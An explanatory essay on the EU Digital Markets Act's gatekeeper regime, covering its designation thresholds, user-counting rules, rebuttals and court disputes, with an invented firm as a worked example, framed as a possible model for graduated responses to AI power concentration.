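# The EU Digital Markets Act's gatekeeper regime as a model for graduated responses to AI power

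## What the Digital Markets Act regulates and how its steps fit together

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, places a fixed set of duties on the largest digital platforms serving people and businesses in the EU. The duties apply to a firm once the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it as a "gatekeeper" for one or more of its services. The Commission's 2026 review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Meta and Microsoft. Among other duties, these firms must let users uninstall apps, let businesses tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and ask for consent before combining personal data across services. A gatekeeper that breaches its duties risks a fine and, after repeated breaches, possibly an order to sell part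 of its business.

### Why the EU added rules in advance

The EU already had law against the abuse of market power. Article 101 of its main economic treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position, and both still apply to gatekeepers. EU legislators explained why they thought these rules were insufficient in the DMA's recitals, the numbered reasons that precede its articles. Enforcement comes after the conduct and requires a long investigation of complex facts in each case. Article 102 also covers only firms that dominate a defined market, while a platform can control businesses' access to their customers without being dominant in that legal sense.

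An app store might forbid developers to tell customers about lower prices on their own websites. Under Article 102, officials have to define the market in which the store competes, show that the store dominates it and that the rule harms competition, and then answer the store's argument that the rule has benefits. The DMA removes most of that work. Article 5(4) already obliges every gatekeeper to let businesses promote such offers free of charge, so officials need only determine whether the store's terms comply. Lawyers call this "ex ante" regulation, as opposed to "ex post" regulation, which follows the harm. According to the recitals, markets with gatekeepers should stay open and fair "independently from the actual, potential or presumed effects" of a particular gatekeeper's conduct on competition.

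Fixed duties make enforcement faster but somewhat less accurate. They prohibit a restriction even if it turns out to help customers, whereas an authority working case by case could clear it. The DMA allows exceptions on grounds such as public health or public security, but it has no general efficiency defence.

Whether the bargain is a good one depends on how hard the harm would be to undo, and the legislators relied on the economics of platforms to judge this. Adding one more user costs almost nothing. Network effects make a service more useful as more people join it, and users who have built up contacts, purchases or data in one place find it hard to leave. A platform with a large enough lead can become unassailable, a process economists call "tipping". Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer, special advisers to the EU's then competition commissioner, described digital market power as "sticky"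 in a report that the European Commission quotes. If a market has already tipped by the time an authority wins its case, a fine does little for rivals that have left the market.

Some EU countries had begun to write their own platform rules, and the legislators also wanted one rulebook in place of up to 27. The DMA therefore rests on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, and it bars national governments from imposing further duties on gatekeepers for the same purpose.

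In 2020, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, encouraged the Commission to explore rules of this kind, and an expert group reached the same view. The Commission published its proposal that December. According to the chronology at europeansources.info, the Council settled its position on 25 November 2021 and the Parliament on 15 December, and the two struck a deal on 24 March 2022. They signed the law on 14 September 2022, and it entered into force on 1 November.

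The duties took effect later. The DMA began to apply on 2 May 2023, and the Commission designated the first gatekeepers on 5 September 2023. Those firms then had six months to comply. Most changes in their behaviour became visible only in March 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed the law.

### The main terms and the ten kinds of service

The DMA has two stated aims, contestability and fairness. Contestability is the ability of other firms to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and to challenge the gatekeeper on the merits of what they offer. EU legislators defined unfairness as an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users that gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage. Weak contestability and unfairness reinforce each other. A seller with no other platform to use has to accept worse terms, which leave sellers and would-be rivals with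 less money to build an alternative.

A business user is a person or company that uses a platform, in a commercial or professional capacity, to provide goods or services to end users. An end user is anyone else who uses it. A hotel that lists its rooms on Booking.com is a business user, and a traveller who books one is an end user. Cloud computing customers are harder to classify because many companies rent capacity purely for their own purposes. Under the recitals, such companies can count as end users.

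Under Article 3 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a gatekeeper is a firm that has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provides a "core platform service" that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users, and holds an entrenched and durable position or will foreseeably hold one in the near future. Offering a core platform service does not by itself raise concern under the DMA, since many firms do so without being an important gateway.

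The law names ten categories of core platform service. The table shows them alongside the 23 services for which the European Commission listed the seven firms as gatekeepers as of April 2026.

| Core platform service | Gatekeepers' services, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Online intermediation (marketplaces, app stores and the like) | Google Maps, Google Play, Google Shopping, Amazon Marketplace, Apple's App Store, Booking.com |
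| Online search engines | Google Search |
| Online social networks | TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn |
| Video-sharing platforms | YouTube |
| "Number-independent" communications (messaging apps) | WhatsApp, Messenger |
| Operating systems | Google Android, iOS, iPadOS, Windows PC OS |
| Web browsers | Chrome, Safari |
| Virtual assistants | None |
| Cloud computing | None |
| Online advertising | The advertising services of Google, Amazon and Meta |

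Alphabet accounts for eight of the 23 designated core platform services, and Booking and ByteDance account for one each. No cloud service was designated until 8 December 2026, when the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

The Commission designates a firm as a gatekeeper only for particular services. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn, but the Commission declined to designate it for its browser, Edge. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged that decision in court. The Act covers a fixed list of ten service categories. The Commission can investigate whether to add another, but it can only propose the change, and the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law.

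### Who decides, who advises and who reviews

The Commission designates gatekeepers, interprets their duties and imposes the penalties. National competition authorities may look into a possible breach on their own territory, but they have to stop once the Commission opens proceedings, because the European Union made the Commission the sole enforcer. Three or more national governments together can ask the Commission to investigate whether a firm should be a gatekeeper, and a single government can ask it to investigate systematic breaches. The Commission then has four months to examine whether there are reasonable grounds to open an investigation.

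Two bodies advise the Commission. The Digital Markets Advisory Committee, made up of member state representatives, gives an opinion on most of the important decisions, and the Commission publishes that opinion alongside the decision. A high-level group of up to 30 members brings together European networks of telecoms, data protection, competition, consumer and media regulators. It advises more broadly on consistency with other laws and on whether the DMA's rules need to change.

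Firms can, and often do, challenge the Commission's decisions before the General Court and then, on points of law only, before the Court of Justice. In July 2026 the General Court upheld Apple's designation for the App Store and iOS, as Xinhua reported in *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). In June 2026 an EU court ruled partly for Meta in another DMA dispute, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). The courts have full power over fines and can cancel, reduce or raise them.

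### The sequence of steps

| Step | What happens | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | The law presumes that the firm is a gatekeeper | The firm reaches set levels of turnover or market value and of users |
| Rebuttal | The firm argues that, exceptionally, it fails the legal test despite its numbers | The firm's own choice when it reports those numbers |
| Designation | The Commission names the firm a gatekeeper and lists its gateway services | The presumption stands, or a market investigation shows that the firm passes the test without all the numbers |
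| Duties | The firm must meet every duty relevant to each listed service | Six months pass after the listing |
| Specification | The Commission spells out what the firm must do to meet a particular duty | The Commission's initiative or the firm's request |
| Fine | The firm pays up to 10% of its yearly worldwide turnover | A formal finding that it breached the DMA |
| Higher fine | The ceiling rises to 20% | The same or a similar breach, on the same service, within eight years |
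| Structural remedy | The Commission may change what the firm owns, for example by ordering a sale | At least three findings of breach within eight years, followed by a market investigation |

The rows are in rough order of severity, but a case need not pass through all of them. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper without first specifying what compliance means. It can also find a breach and order the firm to stop without fining it. The step in the last row requires both a number of past breaches and an investigation showing that the gatekeeper has maintained, strengthened or extended its position.

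Most of the practical work happens outside the steps in the table, in meetings where European Commission officials, the gatekeeper and affected businesses argue over how a product should change. The Commission calls this "regulatory dialogue". By April 2026 it had opened four specification proceedings and seven investigations into non-compliance. Two of the investigations had ended in fines, one for Apple and one for Meta. A third had closed without a finding of breach after Apple changed its product. The other four were still running, and no firm was near the steps at the bottom of the table.

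### A status that is nearly binary

For the most part, the burden shown in the table does not grow with the size of the firm. Articles 5 and 6 of the European Union law require a gatekeeper to comply with "all obligations" in them for each listed service. Once a service has passed the thresholds (for end users, 45 million a month in the EU) and the Commission has listed it, it takes on no new duties if its audience triples. Booking, which has one listed service, is subject to the same articles as Alphabet, which has eight.

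In practice, a gatekeeper's duties vary with the kind of service it offers, not with how powerful it has become. The duty to open up to rival messaging apps applies only to its messaging apps, and the duty to share search data with competitors applies only to its search engines.

The DMA has only one lower tier, for firms that are not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. The Commission may designate such a firm early and apply only some of the duties, chosen from a list of nine. The list includes letting users take their data elsewhere and letting outside software work with the platform. EU legislators reasoned that it is better to intervene "before the market tips irreversibly", and that such a firm should bear only the duties needed to keep the market open.

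Size still matters in some ways after designation. A gatekeeper must report any other service that grows past the user thresholds, which can add that service to the list the rules cover. Fines are percentages of turnover, so the maximum fine in euros rises as the business grows. Neither effect makes the duties on an already listed service stricter. Nearly all other escalation depends on conduct, namely whether the gatekeeper complies, whether it repeats a breach, and how many findings of non-compliance it accumulates within eight years. The Commission reviews each gatekeeper's status at least every three years to check whether the firm still qualifies. There is no higher grade, so a gatekeeper that met every duty could grow indefinitely without those duties becoming stricter.

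"AI power concentration" means the gathering of economic or political power in few hands through control of advanced AI, computing power or access to users. The DMA already deals with part of this. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes an internet "dominated by the few" and calls cloud computing crucial for the development of AI. A response that rises with measured indicators is attractive mostly because of timing. Strict rules imposed early burden firms that may never become powerful, while rules that wait for proof of harm may come too late to reverse a firm's position. If lawmakers set the indicators and the matching duties in advance, they settle the timing before any firm is strong enough to bargain over it. The indicators then have to track the power in question, and the DMA's numerical thresholds cover turnover,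 market value and users but not political influence.

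## The numbers that presume a firm is a gatekeeper

The legal test for a gatekeeper uses the terms "significant", "important" and "entrenched", which lawyers could argue over for years. Article 3(2) of the DMA therefore sets a numerical threshold for each requirement, and the law presumes that a firm reaching every threshold is a gatekeeper.

| Requirement in Article 3(1) | Number in Article 3(2) |
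|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The firm must also offer the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
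| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The financial thresholds apply to the whole corporate group, while the user thresholds apply to a single service. A loss-making app with 45 million users can therefore meet both if it belongs to a rich group, while an equally popular app from an independent firm worth €20 billion falls short on the financial one.

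European Union legislators explained these measures in the recitals. High turnover combined with many users suggests that a firm already earns well from those users. A high market value suggests that investors expect it to do so, even if turnover is still low. Either one gives the firm the means to buy other companies. When many businesses depend on one service to reach many people, its owner can influence how those businesses operate. Three years of such numbers suggest that the firm's position is hard for rivals to challenge. The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population.

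The test is easier to follow as a formula. Each letter stands for a statement that is true or false:

- T: the group's EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years.
- V: its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last financial year. A firm without listed shares uses an equivalent fair market value.
- S: it offers the same core platform service in at least three member states.
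- U₁, U₂, U₃: the service had at least 45 million monthly end users and at least 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in the last financial year (U₁), the year before (U₂) and the year before that (U₃).

Presumption = [(T or V) and S] and [U₁] and [U₁ and U₂ and U₃]

U₁ appears twice because the last financial year is also one of the three. A service that passes the entrenchment test has already passed the gateway test, so the formula shortens to:

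Presumption = (T or V) and S and U₁ and U₂ and U₃

A firm can meet either the turnover or the market value threshold, but it must meet every other part of the test. If it misses one of those parts, it is not presumed to be a gatekeeper, however far it exceeds the rest.

### An example

Larkmere is an invented firm with a video-sharing service in 19 member states. Its financial year is the calendar year.

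| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU turnover | €3.1 billion | €4.4 billion | €5.8 billion |
| Average market value | €40 billion | €61 billion | €92 billion |
| Monthly end users in the EU | 38 million | 47 million | 58 million |
| Yearly business users in the EU | 14,000 | 21,000 | 30,000 |

At the end of 2026, Larkmere fails on turnover but passes on market value, so it meets the first requirement. It meets the second with 58 million end users and 30,000 business users. It fails the third because it had only 38 million end users in 2024. Larkmere is therefore not presumed to be a gatekeeper and need not report anything to the Commission.

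If Larkmere keeps its market value and its users through 2027, it will meet all the thresholds on 31 December. It then has until the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission, which has until about early May to decide. The duties would start to apply around November 2028, almost four years after the start of the first year in which the service passed 45 million users. The three-year rule excludes services that are only briefly popular, but it is slow for a market that might tip towards one firm within that time. To act sooner, the Commission would have to open a market investigation.

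### How firms count their users

An annex to the Digital Markets Act explains how to count users. A person counts once a month for each service they use, however often they open it. The monthly figure is an average over "the largest part of the financial year", so a firm can leave out a month with an unforeseen peak or drop, but not regular events such as annual sales. Business users count by account, so a retailer with five business accounts on a marketplace counts five times.

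People who use a service without signing in are harder to count. If a firm has figures for signed-in users, it must submit them, because they carry the least risk of counting somebody twice. If people can also use the service without an account, the firm must add a second figure for them, based for example on internet addresses or cookies (small files that a website stores in a browser). One person with a phone, a laptop and an office computer may be counted as three people, while a family sharing a tablet may be counted as one. The annex makes the firm responsible for avoiding both errors but gives no legal basis for tracking users. The firm therefore has to submit the "best approximation" it can produce, and the Commission can demand a different measure if it doubts the result.

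Such a dispute could decide when Larkmere meets all three requirements. Suppose its 38 million users in 2024 were only the signed-in ones, and including visitors without accounts raised the count to 46 million. If the Commission accepted the larger figure as more accurate, Larkmere would meet the requirements a year earlier.

The definition of an active user also changes from one kind of service to another:

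| Service | Active end user (monthly) | Active business user (yearly) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Anyone who makes a query | A business with a website in the search index |
| Operating system | Anyone who uses a device running it | A developer who publishes, updates or offers a program for it |
| Virtual assistant | Anyone who engages with it in any way | A developer who offers an application for it, or makes an existing one accessible through it |
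| Cloud computing | Anyone who uses any of the provider's cloud services in return for some kind of payment | A business that provides cloud services hosted on the provider's infrastructure |
| Advertising on the firm's own sites | Anyone who sees an advertisement | An advertiser whose advertisement appears at least once |

The threshold of 10,000 business users is therefore much easier to reach in some categories than in others. A bakery with a website counts as a business user of a search engine without doing anything, but a developer has to build something to count as a business user of a virtual assistant. An AI chatbot might fall into either category, and the choice of category could decide whether it meets the threshold.

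Enterprise contracts raise a different problem. If a hospital group rents cloud capacity and 20,000 employees use software that runs on it, the provider might have one end user or 20,000. The law defines an end user as a "natural or legal person", which could mean the hospital group or each employee. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers had avoided designation because most of their business comes through such contracts, which make individual users hard to count.

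Firms can also change their user counts. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, and the Commission took the service off the list once fewer than 10,000 remained.

### The rule against splitting a service

Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids a firm from dividing a service by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to get around the thresholds, for example by splitting one service with 60 million users into two with 30 million each. If the Commission suspects that a firm has done so, it can demand the information it needs to find out, and it can still designate the firm despite the split.

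Under the counting rules, a firm may not treat services of the same category as separate mainly because they have different web addresses or cover different countries, so a marketplace's German and French sites count together. But the firm must count two services in the same category separately if people use them for different purposes. Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping can therefore each be a separate service, although all three are online intermediation services.

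Purpose is a matter of judgement, and firms have an interest in defining it narrowly. According to the European Commission, Apple's failed court challenge included an objection to treating its App Store as a single service.

### From self-assessment to decision

Each firm has to check its own figures. Once it meets all the thresholds, it has two months to notify the Commission and supply the figures for every service that passes the user test. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to designate the firm. When an existing gatekeeper reports a further service, only the three years of user numbers count.

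Unless the firm attaches a rebuttal to its notification, the Commission has little to decide beyond whether the figures are right.

A firm cannot escape review for long by failing to notify the Commission. The Commission must check at least once a year whether new firms qualify, and it can order a firm to hand over its figures. If a firm that failed to notify also misses the deadline for supplying those figures, the Commission can designate it based on the information available. If the firm supplies them, even late, the normal procedure applies.

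The Commission can also fine a firm up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to notify or for supplying incorrect or incomplete information. That is a tenth of the ordinary ceiling for breaching a gatekeeper duty, but a group with €60 billion in turnover could still be fined up to €600 million. Hiding a service is therefore risky when the Commission can estimate its audience from outside.

### What the Commission can adjust

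The Commission can update the counting method and the definitions of active users, but not the thresholds. It makes these updates through delegated acts, which are rules that the Parliament and the Council allow it to make itself. Either institution can block such an act within two months, or four if it asks for more time. Under the recitals, delegated acts "should not amend the quantitative thresholds", so replacing 45 million with 40 million, or €75 billion with €100 billion, takes a new law.

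Changing how users are counted can have the same effect as changing the threshold. If the Commission ruled that every employee behind a cloud contract counted as an end user, a provider's total could multiply while the threshold stayed at 45 million. The euro thresholds can also fall in real terms without anyone deciding to change them, because Article 3 does not link them to inflation. As prices rise, they gradually cover smaller firms.

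### Where the figures came from

Commission officials arrived at the figures largely by testing which firms different combinations would catch. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report Annexes* (2020) compares a stricter set of thresholds, which would cover five to seven companies, with a looser set that would cover 10 to 15. The looser set combined EU turnover of €6.5 billion to €7.5 billion with a single service that had 30 to 45 million end users and 10,000 business users. The stricter set required at least two core platform services. Officials also tried a €1 billion turnover threshold but dropped it because it would have caught more than 25 providers, many of them wrongly in the officials' view.

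The final law's thresholds resemble the top of the ranges in the looser set. By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers, fewer than the 10 to 15 that officials expected.

This method works when officials already know roughly which firms worry them, because they can adjust the thresholds until the list of gatekeepers matches. It is much less useful in a young industry, where nobody yet knows which firms will matter.

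The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the first draft of the DMA's assessment in November 2020. It passed the second with reservations on 10 December, five days before the Commission published its proposal. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) asked officials to show why the thresholds were "a robust and reliable trigger" across all the services. It also observed that investigating every firm individually, without fixed numbers, seemed the best way to avoid both wrongly including firms and wrongly leaving them out.

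Officials replied that they had collected more data and slightly changed the values, and that the number of firms caught had stayed the same. They concluded that small variations made little difference. This answers only half of the reviewers' question, because it shows that the list does not depend on the exact figures but does not show that the right firms are on it.

The negotiations then changed the financial thresholds but not the user numbers. The EU's December 2020 proposal had set the thresholds at €6.5 billion in turnover or €65 billion in market value. Andreas Schwab, who led the Parliament's work on the law, suggested raising the market value to €100 billion in June 2021, and the members later settled on €80 billion, according to Frontier Economics' *Latest draft of Digital Markets Act agreed*. The March 2022 deal set the thresholds at €7.5 billion in turnover or €75 billion in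 market value, according to Agence Europe's *DMA designation thresholds and interoperability at heart of provisional agreement*. Both figures are compromises, and no economic theory makes €75 billion the point at which a firm becomes powerful.

### Size as a stand-in for power

In *The Digital Markets Act*, an early critique, Portuese (2021) called the concept of a gatekeeper "nebulous" and the separation of digital from other markets arbitrary. A narrower objection is that the thresholds measure a firm's size, while the law is meant to address how much others depend on it. The user threshold covers a service whose 50 million users could all switch tomorrow, but not one whose 5 million users have no alternative.

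The thresholds have produced both false positives and false negatives. Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that Apple Maps and Apple Ads, its advertising service, had met them, and ten weeks later the Commission concluded that neither was an important gateway. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services fell below the thresholds, although Kirkwood puts their shares of the world market at about 28% and 21%. The Commission eventually designated both after an investigation, but correcting this error took far longer than correcting the first.

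Defenders of the thresholds can answer that they were meant to make designation fast and predictable. EU legislators wanted a "fast designation process" for the firms most likely to qualify. The first designations came about four months after the DMA began to apply, almost exactly the two months for notification plus 45 working days. The cloud investigations, which could not rely on the thresholds, took almost 13 months. If every gatekeeper had needed an investigation that long, the first duties would have started to apply much later. Numerical thresholds also let a firm predict its designation and leave less room for lobbying over which firms are designated. The EU made a similar choice in its AI Act, which uses the computing power used to train a model as a trigger.

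That answer justifies having numbers, but not necessarily these ones. The share of people who also use a rival service, which economists call multi-homing, would be a closer measure of dependence. Commission officials considered it in 2020 but dropped it because they wanted objective figures. Turnover comes from a firm's accounts, whereas measuring multi-homing would require surveys and a decision about which services count as rivals. That decision would bring back much of the argument over market definition that the DMA was meant to avoid.

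## How firms contest the presumption and leave the list

Because the thresholds measure size rather than dependence, Article 3(5) of the DMA lets a firm that meets them all argue that it should still not be a gatekeeper for a particular service. The firm bears the burden of proving that, "exceptionally" and because of the circumstances in which the service operates, it fails at least one of the three underlying requirements: having a significant impact on the internal market, providing an important gateway, and holding an entrenched position. It must send its evidence with its notification, because the EU courts will not consider material that the Commission never saw.

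The text of the law gives the Commission two ways to respond to a rebuttal. If the arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, it can reject them and designate the firm within the usual 45 working days. If they do, it can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. In practice, the Commission has also accepted some rebuttals without an investigation, when it found that the firm had "clearly and comprehensively" shown that its service did not meet the test. The General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), a ruling on TikTok's designation, records this practice and sets out most of what firms know about rebuttals.

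### Which arguments count, and how strong they must be

Under Recital 23 of the DMA, the Commission should consider only points that "directly relate" to the thresholds, such as how far a service exceeds the user numbers, how many member states the firm operates in, and how many years the service has met the thresholds. A firm cannot dispute how to define its market or argue that its conduct brings efficiencies. Considering those arguments would slow designation under the DMA.

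Suppose that Larkmere, the invented video-sharing firm, has met every threshold and wants to avoid designation. It could submit EU-wide data showing that its viewers spend far more time on other video services, where the same businesses also reach them. That evidence is relevant to whether Larkmere is an important gateway. Larkmere could not argue that it competes with television and therefore holds only 4% of the entertainment market, or that its recommendations save viewers time.

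ByteDance complained that the Commission had dismissed its "qualitative" arguments, those without figures. The General Court held that an argument needs no figures as long as it bears directly on one of the presumptions, and that the examples in the recital are not a complete list. The only example that concerns entrenchment is the number of years above the thresholds, which the presumption of entrenchment already measures, so firms could never rebut that presumption if nothing else counted.

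ByteDance also argued for a low standard of proof, under which mere doubts, or evidence that looked sound at first sight, would be enough to trigger a market investigation. The court read the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" as setting a higher standard, under which a firm's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. But the court noted that a firm does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively at this stage, since requiring that would go beyond Article 3(5).

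### Who has succeeded and who has failed

The table lists the main rebuttals since the DMA began to apply.

| Service | Outcome | Date of decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (Alphabet), Outlook.com (Microsoft) | Accepted without an investigation | September 2023 | Not important gateways |
| Samsung's web browser | Accepted without an investigation | September 2023 | Not an important gateway |
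| iMessage (Apple) | Accepted after an investigation | February 2024 | Not an important gateway |
| Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after an investigation | February 2024 | Not important gateways |
| X | Accepted after an investigation | October 2024 | Not an important gateway |
| Apple Maps | Accepted without an investigation | February 2026 | Relatively low use in the EU |
| Apple Ads | Accepted without an investigation | February 2026 | Limited scale in online advertising |
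| TikTok (ByteDance) | Rejected | September 2023 | Far above the user thresholds and growing fast |
| Messenger (Meta) | Rejected | September 2023 | Very many business users, and evidence that was too general |
| Facebook Marketplace (Meta) | Rejected | September 2023 | Arguments not sufficiently substantiated |

*Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (Pingen, 2026) gives the reasons for the two Apple decisions of 2026. Eight of the ten successful services belong to Alphabet, Apple or Microsoft, which remain gatekeepers for other services. Only Samsung and X avoided the regime entirely.

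Most of the services that successfully contested the presumption were much smaller than a designated rival: Bing beside Google Search, Samsung's browser beside Chrome, Apple Maps beside Google Maps. TikTok failed even though it was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. It had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold, and the number was still rising.

Gmail and Outlook.com do not fit this pattern, since both are very large. Meta argued that if email services with millions of users were not gateways, Messenger should not be one either. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court of the European Union distinguished the products because anyone can write to a Gmail address from another email provider, whereas a business that wants to message someone on Messenger has to use Messenger. Google may therefore host a person's inbox without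 controlling which businesses can reach it.

The quality of the evidence mattered too. Meta told the Commission that Messenger carried no more than 5% of communications between businesses and consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). It also said that in 2020 businesses and consumers held 67 million conversations a day by email and at most 5 million on Messenger. The General Court accepted that such figures could be relevant, but Meta had taken its calculation from competition law without explaining why it suited this test. Meta also reported that 73% of people used more than one messaging service, but that figure covered only Germany in a single year, and Meta gave no data on how much time people spent on each service. Millions of businesses used Messenger, against a threshold of 10,000.

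Meta also argued that business users could not reach anyone through Messenger because they could not start a conversation on it. Meta first produced its supporting document in court, which was too late. The judges added that the argument would have failed anyway, because a business can "reach" customers who contact it first, and Meta sells advertisements that open a Messenger chat when clicked.

### ByteDance v Commission

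TikTok arrived in the EU in its current form in August 2018. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and the Commission rejected its rebuttal and designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September. ByteDance sued in November, and the General Court granted its request for a fast-track procedure. The court dismissed the whole case on 17 July 2024.

ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in each of the three years, so it met the first requirement only through its market value. It objected that this value came mainly from China and was a poor indicator of its importance in Europe. Less than 5% of its worldwide revenue came from the EU. The General Court replied that the threshold applies to a firm's worldwide value, because a firm can use wealth built up in China to strengthen its position in the EU. ByteDance could have tried to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this,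 but it had not, and TikTok's rapid growth in Europe suggested the opposite.

The court ruled that the Commission had made an error of law by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the firm had met the alternative threshold. Low turnover cannot rebut the presumption by itself, since a firm would then have to meet both thresholds rather than either one. But combined with other evidence, it could show that a firm has only a limited presence in the EU and little prospect of earning much from its users there. The error did not change the outcome for ByteDance because its other arguments had failed. The ruling could help a firm whose high valuation rests on business outside the EU and whose European service is not growing.

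On the gateway requirement, ByteDance argued that TikTok lacked an "ecosystem", a group of linked services that makes it harder for users to leave. The court agreed that an ecosystem can be relevant but noted that a service can be a gateway without one. ByteDance also pointed to the larger size of Facebook and Instagram, to users who were active on several platforms, and to weak engagement by advertisers and other businesses. The Commission had already answered the point about size in its decision, saying that one category can have several gatekeepers and that TikTok had grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram without an ecosystem as large as Meta's.

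ByteDance's broadest objection was that its designation would protect dominant companies from newer competitors such as TikTok and so defeat the purpose of the DMA, according to Business Day's *EU court rules TikTok owner ByteDance must keep gatekeeper label* (2024). The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger to Meta and Alphabet in 2018, as Engadget's *TikTok will still be a 'gatekeeper' under the Digital Markets Act* reported, but found that it had quickly consolidated its position since then.

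Meta and Alphabet are gatekeepers too, which weakens the objection because the duties also apply to TikTok's larger rivals. Compliance may still cost a challenger more relative to its revenue, but the three-year rule offers some protection.

### The appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, where 15 judges heard the case in May 2026. Foo (2026), in *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, reports that ByteDance's lawyer told the judges that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach the same people elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that users can still be locked in, for example if particular groups depend on TikTok. If dependence among some groups is enough, a large service will rarely avoid designation by showing that most of its users also use other platforms.

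The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret TikTok's growth. Courthouse News reported ByteDance's complaint that a law meant for entrenched companies was being applied to firms still fighting for market share. The Commission answered that the law exists to act before a fast-growing platform becomes too powerful to challenge. Both descriptions could be true of TikTok in 2023, and the thresholds do not distinguish a firm still competing for market share from one that is becoming entrenched.

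On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi proposed that the court dismiss ByteDance's appeal. His advisory opinion covers only parts of the case and does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and said it requires arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Schrepel (2026) analyses the opinion in detail in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*.

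Biondi also concluded that once a firm's arguments meet the standard in Article 3(5), the Commission cannot reject them without a market investigation. The article provides that the Commission "may" open one, and in the Meta case four months earlier, the General Court had read that word as giving the Commission discretion. If the Court of Justice agrees with Biondi, the Commission will still judge whether a rebuttal meets the standard, but it will have to investigate before rejecting one that does.

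Schrepel criticises the whole arrangement. Under Article 102, the authority must prove its case and analyse the evidence a firm submits in its defence, and the firm can bring new evidence to court. The DMA's designation rules reverse each of these points. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. He attributes the reversal to the law's design, not to a mistake by Biondi. The legislators wanted designation to be quick, and a firm that loses takes on duties rather than a fine. A heavy burden on the firm is therefore easier to defend than it would be in a case about wrongdoing, although the duties can be expensive and last for years.

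### Disputes over what counts as one service

Apple and Meta spent much of their court cases arguing over where one service ends and another begins. Apple argued that its App Store was several services, one for each kind of device. If the General Court had agreed, some of the smaller versions might have fallen below the user thresholds. The court ruled on 8 July 2026 that they form a single service because they all connect app developers with users, Xinhua reported. The court declined to hear Apple's complaint about iMessage, which the Commission had already decided not to designate.

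Meta argued that Messenger was Facebook's chat function and that the two were a single service. If the Commission treated Messenger separately, Meta said, it should count only people who used it apart from Facebook. The General Court rejected both arguments in June 2026. Messenger has its own apps, and most people who use it on a phone do so through those apps. Anyone who sends or receives a message in a given month counts as a user, even if they also use Facebook.

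Meta warned that this way of counting would discourage firms from developing a feature into a separate product. The judges replied that Article 3 does not list innovation among the criteria for designation. That reading is fair, but Meta's concern is real, because a firm that keeps a feature inside an existing service may avoid having a second service on the list.

### How Facebook Marketplace left the list

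A firm that loses at the rebuttal stage can later ask the Commission to amend or repeal its designation. Under Article 4, the Commission can do so, on request or on its own initiative, if the facts behind the designation have changed substantially or if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Facebook Marketplace was the first service to leave the list in this way.

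| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Meta notifies the Commission and submits its rebuttal |
| 26 July 2023 | The Commission sends Meta its preliminary view |
| 31 July 2023 | Meta limits how many listings each user can publish |
| 5 September 2023 | The Commission designates Meta for Marketplace |
| December 2023 and January 2024 | Meta introduces further measures against business use |
| 5 March 2024 | Meta asks the Commission to remove Marketplace |
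| 7 March 2024 | Deadline for Marketplace to comply with the duties |
| 23 April 2025 | The Commission removes Marketplace |
| 3 June 2026 | The General Court annuls the original designation of Marketplace |

Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 yearly business users left in 2024, according to the European Commission. Meta argued that it had turned Marketplace into a service purely for sales between consumers, partly by removing the users whom the Commission had classed as businesses in 2023. Meta also argued that Marketplace was too small to be an important gateway, but the Commission did not need to rule on that argument.

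The removal took more than 13 months from Meta's request, compared with about two months for the original designation. Part of the delay arose because business users are counted yearly, so the Commission could not have complete figures for 2024 until the year ended. Until April 2025, Meta remained legally bound by the duties for a service it had already changed.

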